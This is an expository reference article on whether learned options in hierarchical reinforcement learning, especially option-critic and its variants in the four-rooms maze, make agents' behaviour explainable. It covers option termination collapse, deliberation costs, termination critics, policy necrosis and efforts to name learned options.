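# Learned options as explanations of reinforcement-learning agents

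## Options, and what it takes for them to explain behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for example, a robot's position in a building), takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in every state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

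An ordinary policy chooses one action at a time, and the steps can be very short. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone's controller acts every 0.03 seconds, so a 30-second flight takes 1,000 decisions. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the work between two levels. The upper level picks a course of action that lasts many steps, such as "go to the door", and the lower level carries it out. An option is a widely used way to formalize such a course of action.

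People also describe behaviour in units of about this size, and many researchers have therefore suggested that an agent built from options is easier to inspect and explain. This is plausible when a designer has written the options, but much less obvious when the agent has learned them.

### What an option is

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

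- I is the initiation set, the states in which the agent may start the option.
- π is the intra-option policy. While the option runs, π(s, a) is the probability of taking primitive action a in state s. A primitive action is a single one-step action of the environment, such as "move left".
- β is the termination function. For each state s, β(s) is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the option ends when the agent arrives there.

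An option for opening a door, for example, has an initiation set containing the states in which a door is present, a policy for reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and a termination function that ends the option once the door is open. A primitive action is also an option, one that always ends after one step.

Something has to choose among the options, and that is the job of a second policy, the policy over options. The usual way of running the two levels together is call-and-return execution:

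1. In the current state, the policy over options picks one of the options that may start there.
2. The intra-option policy of that option picks a primitive action. The environment returns a reward and a new state.
3. The option ends with the probability that its termination function gives for the new state. If it does not end, the agent goes back to step 2 with the same option.
4. If it ends, the agent goes back to step 1.

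The upper level does nothing between one choice of option and the next. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, calls this "commitment" and lists it as a limitation, because the agent cannot change course halfway even if the option has become a poor choice. For someone watching the agent, commitment looks more like a benefit, because an agent that cannot switch options for a while is easier to follow.

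Knowing which option is running can also help predict what an agent will do. Under an ordinary policy, the state alone fixes the probabilities of the next action, but this is no longer true when options last several steps. Sutton and colleagues point out that an option for picking up an object and an option for putting one down may prescribe different actions in the same intermediate state. Someone who sees a robot arm halfway to the table can then tell which way it will move next only if they also know which option is running. The running option is therefore part of how the agent chooses its actions rather than a label added afterwards, though this does not establish that a person can interpret it.

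### One walk, told twice

Sutton and colleagues illustrated their ideas with a grid of four rooms connected by doorways. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. They gave the agent two built-in options in each room, eight in all. Each option follows a shortest path to one of the room's two doorways and ends when the agent leaves the room, which includes stepping into a doorway.

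Suppose that an agent in such a maze takes 60 steps from the upper-left room to a goal in the middle of the lower-right room. One account of the walk is a list of 60 moves: right, right, down, right, up, right, and so on. Another account has three entries:

- go to the east doorway (steps 1 to 22)
- go to the south doorway (steps 23 to 45)
- go to the goal (steps 46 to 60)

The third entry needs an extra option, since the eight built-in ones lead only to doorways.

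Recording 60 choices among four moves takes 120 bits, while recording two choices between two doorways and one choice among two doorways and a goal takes fewer than four, plus a note of when each option ended. The options also make the details easier to understand. About 20 of the 60 moves will have gone astray, and the agent then has to correct them. A sudden "up" that looks like a change of plan in the list of moves is plainly one of these corrections once we know the agent is following the option "go to the east doorway".

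But the short account works only for a reader who already knows what "go to the east doorway" means in every cell of the room. That is easy here because people designed and named the options. If the agent had learned its options, the record might be "option 2, option 0, option 3". The reader would first have to watch many walks to work out what each option does, and there may be no short way to describe it.

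### How long an option lasts

Three entries for 60 steps means an average of 20 steps per option. The termination function decides whether an agent gets anywhere near that. In the simplest case, the option ends with the same probability b on every arrival, whatever the state. It then lasts exactly k steps with probability (1 − b)^(k − 1) · b. The mean duration follows from a short argument. The option always takes one step. After that step it ends with probability b, and with probability 1 − b it is back where it started, with the same expected time still to run. Writing E for the expected duration,

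E = 1 + (1 − b) · E, and therefore E = 1/b.

An option that ends with probability b at each step lasts 1/b steps on average, which is 20 steps when b = 0.05 and about 1.1 when b = 0.9. Over a walk of 60 steps, the expected number of endings is 60 × b, or 3 when b = 0.05 and 54 when b = 0.9. Describing 60 moves as about 54 options explains nothing more than listing the moves would. Klissarov and colleagues note that a constant ending probability of 1/H gives an expected duration of H steps, so designers can set b to get the average duration they want.

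Averages can mislead in two ways here. First, durations can vary widely around the average. With b = 0.05, options last 20 steps on average, but about 23% end within five steps and about 13% run for more than 40, so a person who knows which option is running still has little idea when it will stop. A doorway option might also average 20 steps, but it ends at a particular place, so a person who knows which option is running can predict where it will stop. Second, the policy over options may pick the same option again as soon as it ends. If it does so with probability q, the average unbroken stretch is 1/(b(1 − q)) steps. With b = 0.9 and q = 0.9, that is about 11 steps, although each choice commits the agent for barely more than one step on average. A plot of the active option over time can therefore make the agent look committed for much longer than it is.

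Improving an agent's performance can also make its options less accurate as explanations of its behaviour. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent with a fixed set of options never loses expected reward, and often gains, if it interrupts an option whenever the value of continuing is lower than the value of choosing afresh. In one of their tests, the agent had to cross an open space using seven options, each of which led to a landmark. The trip took 600 steps when the agent followed every option to the end and 474 with interruption, against a best possible 425 with primitive actions. The agent saved steps by setting off for a landmark and dropping the option before it got there. Somebody who had been told "it is going to the landmark" would have known roughly which way the agent was heading, but would have wrongly expected it to reach the landmark.

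If interruption is taken to the extreme, the agent reconsiders at every step and may never follow an option for more than one step. The options still help it plan, which was the main purpose, but they no longer describe stretches of behaviour. The risk is greater when the agent is learning its options at the same time. Klissarov and colleagues warn that unrestricted interruption can then lead the agent to learn to end every option after a single step, which amounts to flat control.

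### What counts as an explanation

The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to extract or generate explanations of a model's decisions and present them so that non-expert users understand them and can ultimately predict the model's behaviour. *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations* (Rietz, Magg and colleagues, 2022) restates this more briefly, defining an explanation as something that gives reasons for a phenomenon and interpretability as the degree to which the explanation lets humans predict what the model will do. An explanation may therefore not be interpretable. For example, a neural network's weights fully determine its output, so they could count as an explanation, but nobody can predict the network's behaviour by looking at them.

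Other definitions exist. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the field has no standard criteria or clear consensus on what "explainable" means, and that many works treat it as a subjective impression that needs no further attention. Puiutta and Veith quote a rival definition that requires only that a system can present itself "in understandable terms to a human", without specifying how to check this.

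The advantage of prediction is that researchers can test it. They can show people an agent with and without the explanation, ask what it will do next, and count the correct answers. But prediction does not capture everything people want from an explanation. A commuter can predict when the 8:15 train will leave without knowing why it leaves then. Similarly, an option may be interpretable, in the sense that its name helps people predict the agent's behaviour, and still explain very little about why the agent behaves that way.

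### The claim for options

Klissarov and colleagues argue in general terms that hierarchy can help people understand an agent. In their example, a robot moves through a building. The forces at its joints are hard for a person to interpret, but a sequence of skills such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" is easy to follow. People could keep track of the agent's reasoning at that level and correct it. The researchers argue that as agents become more powerful and their mistakes more serious, hierarchy could provide an "interpretable interface for AI alignment", which humans could use to check whether an agent is pursuing the goals they want.

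Klissarov and colleagues concede that "not all HRL [hierarchical reinforcement learning] algorithms produce interpretable behaviour", so the claimed benefit is limited to those that do. The first version of their paper, released in June 2025, called this benefit a "unique advantage". A later revision omits that phrase but keeps the concession.

Put this way, the claim is hard to dispute but uninformative, because interpretable behaviour is by definition easier to understand. The survey has little on which methods produce such behaviour. Its summary table marks what 15 families of methods contribute to exploration, transfer between tasks and credit assignment (working out which decisions led to a reward), but has no column for interpretability. The robot example starts with skills that already have English names, so it assumes the hard part, which is learning skills that people can interpret.

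The same survey mentions that abstraction can hide important details as well as reveal the broad picture, as it does in computer programs. Its example is a ready-made door-opening skill that fails when a door is stuck. The example concerns performance, but the same problem affects explanation, because an observer who reads "opening the door" does not learn why the door is still shut.

In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) notes that researchers developed hierarchical methods to improve performance and generalisation, not to explain behaviour. Sutton and colleagues wanted faster planning and learning. With doorway options, their planner had accurate values for the whole maze after two rounds of calculation, while with primitive actions the accurate region grew by one cell per round. Interest in explanation came later, and 12 of the 20 works on hierarchical policies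 that Saulières lists focus on interpretability.

### Where the names come from

A learned option gets both its policy and its ending rule from training. In a supplied subtask, a designer has defined and named the goal, though the agent may still learn how to achieve it. The doorway options of the four-rooms maze were supplied outright. A more typical case is MAXQ, an older hierarchical method that Klissarov and colleagues describe, in which the designer lays out a hierarchy of subtasks and the agent learns a policy for each. By contrast, *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) specifies only the number of options and lets the task's reward shape the rest.

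Subtasks supplied by a designer already have names. If people understand an agent better because it reports that it is "fetching a plate", the credit goes largely to the designer who defined that subtask. Supplying subtasks is a good way to build an understandable agent, but it does not show that agents discover understandable units by themselves. A learned option has only a number, so someone has to look at what it does and find a name that fits. Naming is harder for a team of agents, because a joint option specifies the coordinated behaviour of several agents and the name has to describe all of it.

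Some methods encourage their options to differ by training a second model to predict, from the behaviour, which option is running. Klissarov and colleagues observe that this ensures only that the options are separable. For example, a model may distinguish two ways of wandering around a room that people have no words for.

### What the name of an option leaves open

Even a well-named option explains only part of an agent's behaviour. At step 10 of the walk through the maze, an observer can tell from the option's name that the agent is heading for the east doorway, but not why it chose that doorway over the south one, which also leads towards the goal. That choice depends on the policy over options, which in a modern agent is often a neural network, no more readable than the policy of an agent without options. The name also doesn't fully explain why the agent moved up at step 10 and not right.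 To explain that, the observer has to look inside the intra-option policy, which may be another network.

Saulières sorts explanation methods in a similar way, by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a single action. Knowing the option can help an observer interpret a single action, but it doesn't explain the action. Rietz and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car at an intersection, where the pedestrians it has to take into account depend on where it is about to turn. An explanation of one steering command is therefore ambiguous until the observer knows the car's current goal. They use the goal as context for a separate explanation, which splits the value of each action into parts such as avoiding obstacles and making progress. They support the claim that this makes actions easier to interpret by analysing examples, not by testing it on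 people. Still, it is sensible to use the option to narrow down what the agent is trying to do and another method to give the reasons for its actions.

### Five questions

"Learned options make agents easier to explain" is really several claims, and an agent can satisfy one while failing another. It helps to ask about each separately:

- Persistence: how long does an option keep control once the agent has chosen it?
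- Distinctness: do different options do recognisably different things, which a person could name?
- Faithfulness: does the named option really determine what the agent does next?
- Stability: do the same options reappear when training continues, or when researchers repeat it with another random seed (the number that sets the random choices made in training)?
- Usefulness to people: do people who get the explanation predict, judge or work with the agent better than people who do not?

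We wrote these questions for this reference because there is no agreed standard, and other people might reasonably draw up a different list.

Persistence is the easiest to measure and to overrate. An agent could run a single option for all 60 steps of the walk. Describing its behaviour as "option 1" would then be true but would explain nothing, because that option would be the whole policy. Distinctness guards against this and against the case where an agent switches between four options that all head for the same doorway.

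Faithfulness needs more care, because the name a person gives an option can be wrong even though, under call-and-return execution, the running option by definition sets the probabilities of the next action. Someone who has watched an option lead to the east doorway 50 times may call it "go to the east doorway" when it actually follows the upper wall. The two descriptions give the same predictions in the familiar maze, but different ones if the doorway is moved. One useful check is to start the option in states where it does not usually run. Another is to force a different option on the agent in the same state. If the agent carries on as before, the original label does not explain its behaviour there.

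Stability matters because people have to learn what the options mean. If option 2 leads east after one training run and south after the next, what a user has learned about it no longer applies and may mislead them. Klissarov and colleagues describe a possible source of instability. The parts of a hierarchical agent are defined in terms of one another, so when training changes one, the target for the others moves as well. They call this a fundamental challenge for the field and consider current understanding of it limited.

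An agent might meet all these criteria and still be no easier to work with, for instance because anyone could already see where it was going. Puiutta and Veith complain that explanation methods often neglect the human side altogether. Researchers can measure persistence, distinctness, stability and much of faithfulness on the agent alone, but to measure usefulness they need to study people, including some who watch the same agent without the explanation.

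## Option-critic in the Four Rooms maze

Option-critic is a good first test of these questions because Bacon and colleagues specified only the number of options. The agent received a reward only for completing the task, not for reaching a doorway or any other place along the way, so any match between its options and units people recognise must come from training.

Klissarov and colleagues consider interpretability a particular strength of the method, writing that it "naturally emerges" when agents learn options directly from the task's reward. Their first example is the four-rooms maze, where learned options tended to end near doorways that nobody had marked.

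### How the agent learns its options

Option-critic has two parts. The actor contains the policy over options, the intra-option policies and the termination functions. The critic estimates how much reward to expect, and the agent uses these estimates to adjust the actor. Three of them matter here:

- Q(s, o, a) is the expected reward if the agent is running option o in state s and takes primitive action a.
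- Q(s, o) is the expected reward from running option o in state s, averaged over the actions its policy might take.
- V(s) is the expected reward from choosing an option afresh in state s. If the agent always picks the option with the highest value, V(s) = max Q(s, o′), where the maximum runs over all options o′.

In the maze, each extra step multiplies the value of the final reward by 0.99, so shorter routes are worth more.

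After every step the agent updates its estimates and then adjusts the running option in two ways. The first adjustment changes the intra-option policy. If θ stands for the policy's parameters, the update is

θ ← θ + α · ∂log π(s, a)/∂θ · Q(s, o, a).

Moving the parameters along the derivative makes action a more likely in state s, and the learning rate α sets the size of the move. Actions with a high expected reward therefore become more likely. In their later experiments on Atari games, Bacon and colleagues subtracted Q(s, o) from Q(s, o, a), so an action became more likely only if its expected reward was above the option's average.

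The second adjustment changes the termination function in the state s′ where the agent has just arrived. With ϑ for its parameters,

ϑ ← ϑ − α · ∂β(s′)/∂ϑ · (Q(s′, o) − V(s′)).

The expression in brackets is the option advantage, the value of continuing the current option minus the value of choosing again. When the advantage is negative, the two minus signs cancel and the option becomes more likely to end in s′. Bacon and colleagues note that this resembles the interruption rule of Sutton and colleagues.

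Neither update contains anything about rooms, doorways or how long an option should last. Training keeps whatever combination of moves and endings brings more reward.

### The doorway maps

In the maze experiment, the agent started in a random cell and had to reach a goal in the east doorway. It received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. One move in three failed and sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell. After 1,000 episodes (attempts at the task), the researchers moved the goal to a random place in the lower-right room. Averaged over 350 runs, the option-critic agent recovered from the change faster than two agents that used only primitive actions.

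The learned options were more likely to end near doorways, both with four options and with eight, which fits the intuition that doorways are good subgoals. Sutton and colleagues had built that knowledge into their options by hand, whereas option-critic learned where to end its options during training.

This result is encouraging, but the evidence for it is a set of maps showing the termination probabilities of an agent with four options. Bacon and colleagues give no figure for how much more likely an option is to end at a doorway than elsewhere. The maps also do not show where each option leads or how long it lasts, and an observer would need to know both. An option can be likely to end at a doorway it seldom reaches. And if an option ended with probability 0.9 at a doorway and 0.6 in the middle of a room, the doorways would stand out clearly on a map, but the option would last less than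 two steps on average even in mid-room.

Ending options at doorways may also hurt performance. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025) trained a simulated robot with option-critic in a four-room maze. In one version the robot learned where to end its options, and in another the researchers set the endings by hand at the doorways and the goal. The hand-set version needed about 350,000 training steps, compared with 164,000 for the learned one, and its routes took 43 steps instead of 32. The researchers suggest that the fixed endings hindered exploration, because an option-critic agent explores largely by trying different options. The results are averages over only five runs, but they suggest that an agent trained for reward has no particular need to end its options where a person would.

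### Why learned options shrink

Bacon and colleagues noticed that their options tended to get shorter during training. They considered this unsurprising, because primitive actions are enough to solve any such task and the reward gives the agent no reason to keep an option going. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) trace the shortening to the termination update. In the maze agent, V(s) is the value of the best option, so the option advantage, Q(s, o) − max Q(s, o′), is never positive.

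In a hypothetical example with two options, the agent arrives in a cell where option A is worth 0.80 and option B is worth 0.75, so V = 0.80.

- If the agent is running B, the advantage is 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05, and B becomes more likely to end in this cell.
- If the agent is running A, the advantage is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, and nothing changes.

No option becomes less likely to end in either case. Each update changes the termination probability only slightly. Suppose this probability is a sigmoid function, β = 1/(1 + e^(−ϑ)), whose slope is β(1 − β), and that B starts at β = 0.5. With the learning rate of 0.25 that Liu and Jing used, one update adds 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05, or about 0.003, to ϑ and raises β to about 0.501. But after a little over 1,000 such updates, B ends in this cell nine times out of ten.

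Option A can also become more likely to terminate, because the value estimates keep changing during training. Suppose B's value later rises to 0.82 while A's stays at 0.80. A now has the negative advantage, so its termination probability starts to increase. B's stays at 0.9 because no update can lower it. Each time the lead changes, the option that has fallen behind becomes more likely to end, and the increase is permanent. In *The Termination Critic*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) note that another option often appears better during learning simply because the value estimates are noisy.

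In the general version of the theorem, V is the average value of the options the agent might pick, including its occasional random choices. If the agent picks A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time, V is 0.7975 in the original example. A then has an advantage of +0.0025 and becomes a little less likely to end, while B is pushed toward ending 19 times as strongly.

### Options that last one step, and options that never end

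Klissarov and colleagues describe two ways in which learned options degenerate. Either every option shrinks to a single step, or one option runs throughout every episode. Johnson and Weitzenfeld observe that in either case the agent becomes an ordinary one without a hierarchy.

The older of two well-known remedies penalizes the agent for switching options. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) calls this penalty a deliberation cost, on the premise that choosing an option takes computation, so a sensible agent should not choose more often than it needs to. The penalty adds a fixed margin η to the option advantage, which becomes Q(s, o) − V(s) + η. Bacon and colleagues had already used a margin of 0.01 as a practical fix in their Atari experiments, and the deliberation cost gave it a justification.

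In the two-option example, a margin of 0.02 works well. A's advantage becomes +0.02, so A becomes less likely to end, while B's is −0.03, so B still learns to end and the agent can switch to A. With a margin of 0.06, both advantages are positive. Neither option learns to end in this cell, and an agent that arrives running B will tend to continue with it even though A is better. The margin has to be larger than the noise in the estimates but smaller than the differences that matter, which vary across states and tasks.

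Harb and colleagues tested the idea on four Atari games. Termination probabilities quickly rose to 100% without the cost, but options lasted much longer with it. In Amidar, where the player must cover a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, options ran for long stretches and ended at certain intersections, where the agent had to choose a direction. They also made sure that these were unbroken runs of one option, not the same option picked again at every step.

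Performance also improved, but it depended heavily on the margin, η. With η = 0.02, the score rose from 512 to 880 in Amidar, from 1,950 to 5,400 in Asterix and from 2,625 to 20,100 in Hero. With η = 0.03, it was only 3,000 in Asterix and 13,490 in Hero. Harb and colleagues argue that longer options are more interpretable because they compress what the agent is doing, and as evidence they show pictures of the agent's path, coloured by option. The Amidar pictures look readable, but the researchers did not test whether they help anyone predict the agent's behaviour.

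Johnson and Weitzenfeld's robot shows how directly the margin controls persistence. They trained it with four options and 11 different margins, five times each:

| Margin | Average option length (steps) | Shortest route (steps) | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 31.4 | 91,826 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 32.0 | 112,610 |
| 0.05 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 239,665 |
| 0.08 | 45.3 | 50.4 | 500,579 |

With no margin, the agent went through about 30 options on a 31-step trip. With a margin of 0.08, one option covered most of the trip, and training ran to the researchers' limit of about 500,000 steps. In a usable middle range, options lasted five to nine steps and the routes were nearly as short as before. But how long options last in that range depends on the margin the researchers chose, so it is not something the agent discovered about the maze.

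The other remedy, the termination critic of Harutyunyan and colleagues, uses reward to train what each option does but not when it ends. The termination function instead learns to make the option's final state predictable. It does this by minimising the entropy H(X | o), where X is the state in which option o ends. This entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 0 bits if the option always ends in the same cell, 1 bit if it ends in either of two cells equally often, and 2 bits if it ends in any of four cells equally often. To estimate the entropy, the agent learns a model of where each option is likely to end from each starting state.

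The termination critic comes closer to giving an observer a known stopping place for each option. Harutyunyan and colleagues compared it with the deliberation cost in the four-rooms maze, moving the goal among eight locations every 20 episodes. Options trained with the termination critic ended mostly in small regions, whereas the deliberation cost tended to push the termination probability to 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere, the two degenerate cases in which an option never ends or ends at every step. The agent also learned the task better with the termination critic.

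However, an option that always ends in the same unremarkable cell by a wall satisfies this objective as well as one that always ends in a doorway. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that training favours cells the agent visits often, and that some options still ended in more than one region. The method makes endings more predictable for someone who has studied the option, but those endings may not be places people have a name for.

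### What happens when every option ends after one step

Both remedies make sense only if lasting options are worth having. Liu and Jing tested whether option-critic benefits from them. In option-critic's best-known result, the agent reaches the goal faster when it has more options. This could be because temporally extended actions help, as many people have concluded, or because adding options gives the agent more separate policies to learn with. To tell these explanations apart, Liu and Jing trained a second set of agents that still had several options to choose from, but whose options always ended after one step.

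The maze had 103 starting cells and a goal in the east doorway. Agents lost 1 point per step, so the best policy was to take the shortest path. The researchers trained each kind of agent with 350 random seeds for 1,000 episodes, then froze each trained agent and calculated exactly how many steps it would need on average, counting at most 1,000 per attempt. They averaged the results over five versions of the maze with different kinds of random movement. They also trained a third set of agents, whose options again ended at every step, but made these agents take some random actions during training.

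| Number of options | Learned endings | Forced to end every step | Forced endings, with random actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

The first two columns differ only slightly, and the differences are within the range of chance for every number of options. Whether or not its options could last, an agent with one option hardly ever reached the goal within 1,000 steps, while an agent with eight reached it about 96% of the time. The benefit of having more options therefore cannot come from their ability to last.

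Liu and Jing also give a theoretical argument about agents that use the same value estimates to choose an option and to decide whether to end it. A learned rule that continues an option only when it is worth strictly more than choosing again will end the option at every step, because nothing is worth more than the best option.

The situation changes if the agent sometimes picks an option in order to explore, while the ending rule depends only on current estimates. For example, a good option might give an average reward of 0.75, while a bad one always gives 0.5. If the good option gives no reward on its first two trials, its estimated value is 0. Exploration could lead the agent to try it again, but the bad option keeps running because its estimate is higher, so the agent never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake. If every option ended after one step, the agent would get another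 chance to try the good one. Liu and Jing also construct an opposite case, in which the current option is the best and blocking exploration avoids wasted trials. The theory therefore shows that learned endings aren't guaranteed to help, but it doesn't show that they always hurt.

### Results in favour of learned endings

Learned endings did help in some experiments. Liu and Jing tested agents in five versions of the maze with the original reward, 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and counted steps during the last 100 training episodes. With two options, agents with learned endings needed 12% to 24% fewer steps in all five versions. With four options, the difference was at most 5% either way. With eight, agents with learned endings needed 11% to 37% more steps. Liu and Jing's explanation is that an ending rule that blocks exploration does more damage when there are more options to explore. In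 versions with neural networks and continuous movement, neither kind of ending was consistently better.

Johnson and Weitzenfeld ran a similar comparison with four options and found a clearer benefit. Their robot needed about 118,000 training steps with learned endings and 173,000 when every option ended after one step, although the final routes were equally long. This is evidence that a learned ending rule can speed up training, but weaker evidence that lasting options help, because the fastest learners in their other experiment were the robots with no margin, whose options lasted about one step on average. One possible explanation is that those options lasted longer early in training, when exploration mattered most, and became shorter later.

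In a follow-up, *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) took trained option-critic agents and changed only how they ran, letting them choose a new option at every step instead of waiting for the current one to end. The agents reached the goal in fewer steps in all 12 settings, with reductions of 6% to 28%. This change would have made no difference if the options had already been ending after every step. The collapse was therefore incomplete in these agents, because their options still lasted more than one step in some places, and that persistence made the agents slower.

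In the same follow-up, however, agents that chose a new option at every step from the start of training did worse than ordinary option-critic agents, even with eight options, where the earlier paper reported the opposite under the same reward. The options may learn different things under the two procedures. In the follow-up, an agent can switch options while the old option's own ending rule still defines its learning target, whereas the earlier agents had no separate ending rule. For now, the safest reading is that persisting with an option may help an agent explore during training but does little once it is trained.

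### Policy necrosis

Liu and Jing traced the improvement from having eight options to the policies inside them, rather than to options that last. In the standard maze agent, each intra-option policy reacts extremely strongly to its first experiences, because the settings multiply every estimated advantage of an action by 250. If four moves start out equally likely and one happens to look better than average by 0.008, a single update raises its probability from 25% to about 71%. If it looks better by 0.032, the update raises its probability above 99.9%. From then on the agent almost never tries the other three moves in that cell, so it can't find out whether one of them is better.

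Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis. An option is necrotic in a cell if its policy there has settled on a move that no optimal policy would make. Because every step carries a penalty, such a move is one that does not shorten the path to the goal. They measured necrosis in the version of the maze with the most random movement, where moves often sent the agent to a random cell.

A typical option was necrotic in about 59% of cells, whether the agent had one option or eight. But the share of cells in which every option was necrotic fell from 59% with one option to 36.5% with two, 15.5% with four and 3.9% with eight. More options helped because they failed in different places, so at least one usually still worked, which Liu and Jing call redundant coverage. The options were more like backups for one another than separate stages of a task.

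To repair the agents, the researchers trained them for 500 episodes as usual, this time with the original reward, and then made copies that took a random action 10% of the time for the rest of training. They switched the random actions off for the final test. With a single option, the unchanged agents needed 307 steps on average and the repaired ones 55, and the repair helped for all 350 seeds. With eight options, the repaired agents were slightly slower than the unchanged ones, at 60 steps against 56. The last column of the table above shows the same pattern when each step is penalized. Agents that took random actions throughout training needed 36.5 steps with one option, and adding more options made them slower, because once one option works everywhere, the others don't help and the agent has to divide its experience among them.

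The test for necrosis requires knowing the right moves in every cell, which is possible in a small maze but rarely elsewhere. The failure also occurs outside the maze's extreme settings. In the neural-network versions, agents with one option needed more than 950 of the permitted 1,000 steps, even at a setting 500 times less extreme. Two ways of adding exploration reduced this to between 156 and 299 steps.

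### What this means for explanations

Liu and Jing measured how quickly agents reached a goal. They did not study explanation, so the consequences below are inferences from their results.

Option-critic's reward does little to train the ending rule to keep an option going, and agents in the main comparison performed equally well when no option could last. Good performance is therefore no evidence that an agent works in meaningful stretches. If a trained agent follows one option for 20 steps, this may reflect the researchers' choice of margin or a collapse that is still under way. Anyone who wants to explain the agent through its options should measure how long they last and check that this doesn't change with more training. Short options would be especially awkward for a person working alongside the agent, who would have to keep up with a new subtask every second or so.

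Necrosis affects faithfulness less directly. The running option still sets the probabilities of the next move, but necrosis can make a person's name for it misleading. Suppose someone watches option 3 lead towards the goal in the cells where the agent normally uses it and calls it "go to the goal". If option 3 is typical, it makes a wrong move in about three cells out of five, so the name would lead to wrong predictions in much of the maze. With eight options, the agent also preferred a necrotic option over an available working one in about 43% of cells, so the explanation "it picked option 3 because option 3 leads to the goal" would often be false.

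Liu and Jing judged every move by whether it led towards the goal, so an option that consistently headed for the wrong doorway would count as necrotic in many cells, even though a person could easily name it. Their figures alone cannot rule this out, but such options are probably uncommon. Necrosis arises because the move learned in each cell is whichever happened to look good first. The moves in neighbouring cells can then easily point in unrelated directions, and no short name would describe the result. Drawing each option's moves on a map of the maze would show which necrotic options can be named. The same check would be useful for the versions of option-critic in which other researchers have added terms for interest, attention or diversity to make the options more specialised.

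The doorway maps still show that options trained on reward alone were more likely to end near doorways, even though nobody had told the agent that doorways were special. The termination update may explain this without the usual assumption that the agent discovered doorways as subgoals. Each time the agent enters a cell while running an option that isn't the best one there, the update makes that option more likely to end in that cell. Every route between rooms passes through a doorway, so doorway cells receive many of these updates. They may also be places where the best option changes. The map of where options end would look much the same in either case. It is useful for showing an observer where the agent passes often or where its choice of option matters, but it can't show that an agent in the middle of a room is heading for the door.

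## Learned options that could be named, and ones that could not

A map of where options end does not show what they do while they run, so several research teams have watched their agents and tried to describe each option in words, with mixed success. Every team named the options of an agent it had built itself, and none had outsiders check the names blind. The teams differed in what they looked at and whether they measured anything.

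### Options that learn where to start

Option-critic lets every option start anywhere, so it ignores the initiation set. Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues (2020), in *Options of Interest*, brought back a version of it that an agent can learn. They gave each option o an interest function I(s, o), a number that is larger in states where the option is a better candidate. The agent multiplies its usual preference for each option by this number. If π(o | s) is the original probability of choosing option o in state s, the new probability is

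I(s, o) · π(o | s) / Σ I(s, o′) · π(o′ | s),

where the sum runs over all options o′. Suppose that the original policy has no preference between two options, and that their interests in some state are 0.9 and 0.1. The agent then picks the option with the higher interest nine times out of ten. An ordinary initiation set is the special case in which interest is always 1 or 0. Interest can also change in small amounts, so the agent can learn it by the same kind of gradual adjustment as the rest of the option. Whenever an option ends, training shifts interest towards the options that promise more reward in that state.

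An option that runs in only one region should be easier to name. In the four-rooms maze, the four options did specialise in different regions, while ordinary option-critic options ended everywhere. The researchers then described pairs of options in three harder tasks:

- In TMaze, a point moves from the foot of a T-shaped maze to a goal at the end of an arm. One option's interest settled on the lower diagonal of the map and the other's on a different region.
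- In HalfCheetah, a simulated cheetah has to run forward. One option dragged its limbs, and the other took much larger, hopping steps.
- In a 3D room from the MiniWorld simulator, the agent has to find a red box by sight. One option scanned the room, and the other went to the box once the agent had located it.

Few learned options are easier to interpret than the MiniWorld pair. The evidence for all three pairs consists of heat maps, sampled trajectories and videos. Khetarpal and colleagues averaged the agents' performance over repeated runs, but did not report how many runs produced the same pair of options or measure how different the options were.

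The cheetah's options also changed after the researchers began rewarding it for running backward. The dragging option specialised in moving forward and the hopping option in moving backward. This helps the agent because it can still move in both directions, whereas both of ordinary option-critic's options ended up moving backward. But anyone who had learned that option 1 means "hop forward" would now be wrong about the direction.

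### Scanning and approaching

Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic*, found the same split between scanning and approaching in the red-box task, using a different method. They paid the agent a bonus for having options that behave differently. Its reward at each step was

(1 − τ) · R + τ · B(s),

where R is the task's reward, B(s) grows with the difference between the options' action probabilities in state s, and τ sets the weight of the bonus.

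They also replaced option-critic's ending rule. Their version compares the bonus in each state with its average over recently visited states:

D(s) = (B(s) − mean of B) / standard deviation of B.

Options become more likely to end where D is positive and less likely where it is negative. Suppose the bonus averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. At a junction where it is 0.9, D is +2 and the options learn to end. In a corridor where it is 0.4, D is −0.5 and they learn to continue. Since D averages zero, the rule does not push every option towards ending after one step, as option-critic's rule tends to do.

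In the red-box task, one option turned the agent on the spot until the box came into view, and the other moved it to the box. In TMaze, options ended in the stem of the T, before the agent had chosen a goal, and a single option then took it to the goal. In the Hopper task, which uses a one-legged robot, options ended in mid-air just before landing, and both helped the robot keep its balance, so an observer could not give them separate names.

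Kamat and Precup based these descriptions on sample runs. They also measured how long each option was active, averaged over 20 runs, but this shows only that both options stayed in use. The bonus doesn't show that the descriptions fit either, since options can differ without being easy to name.

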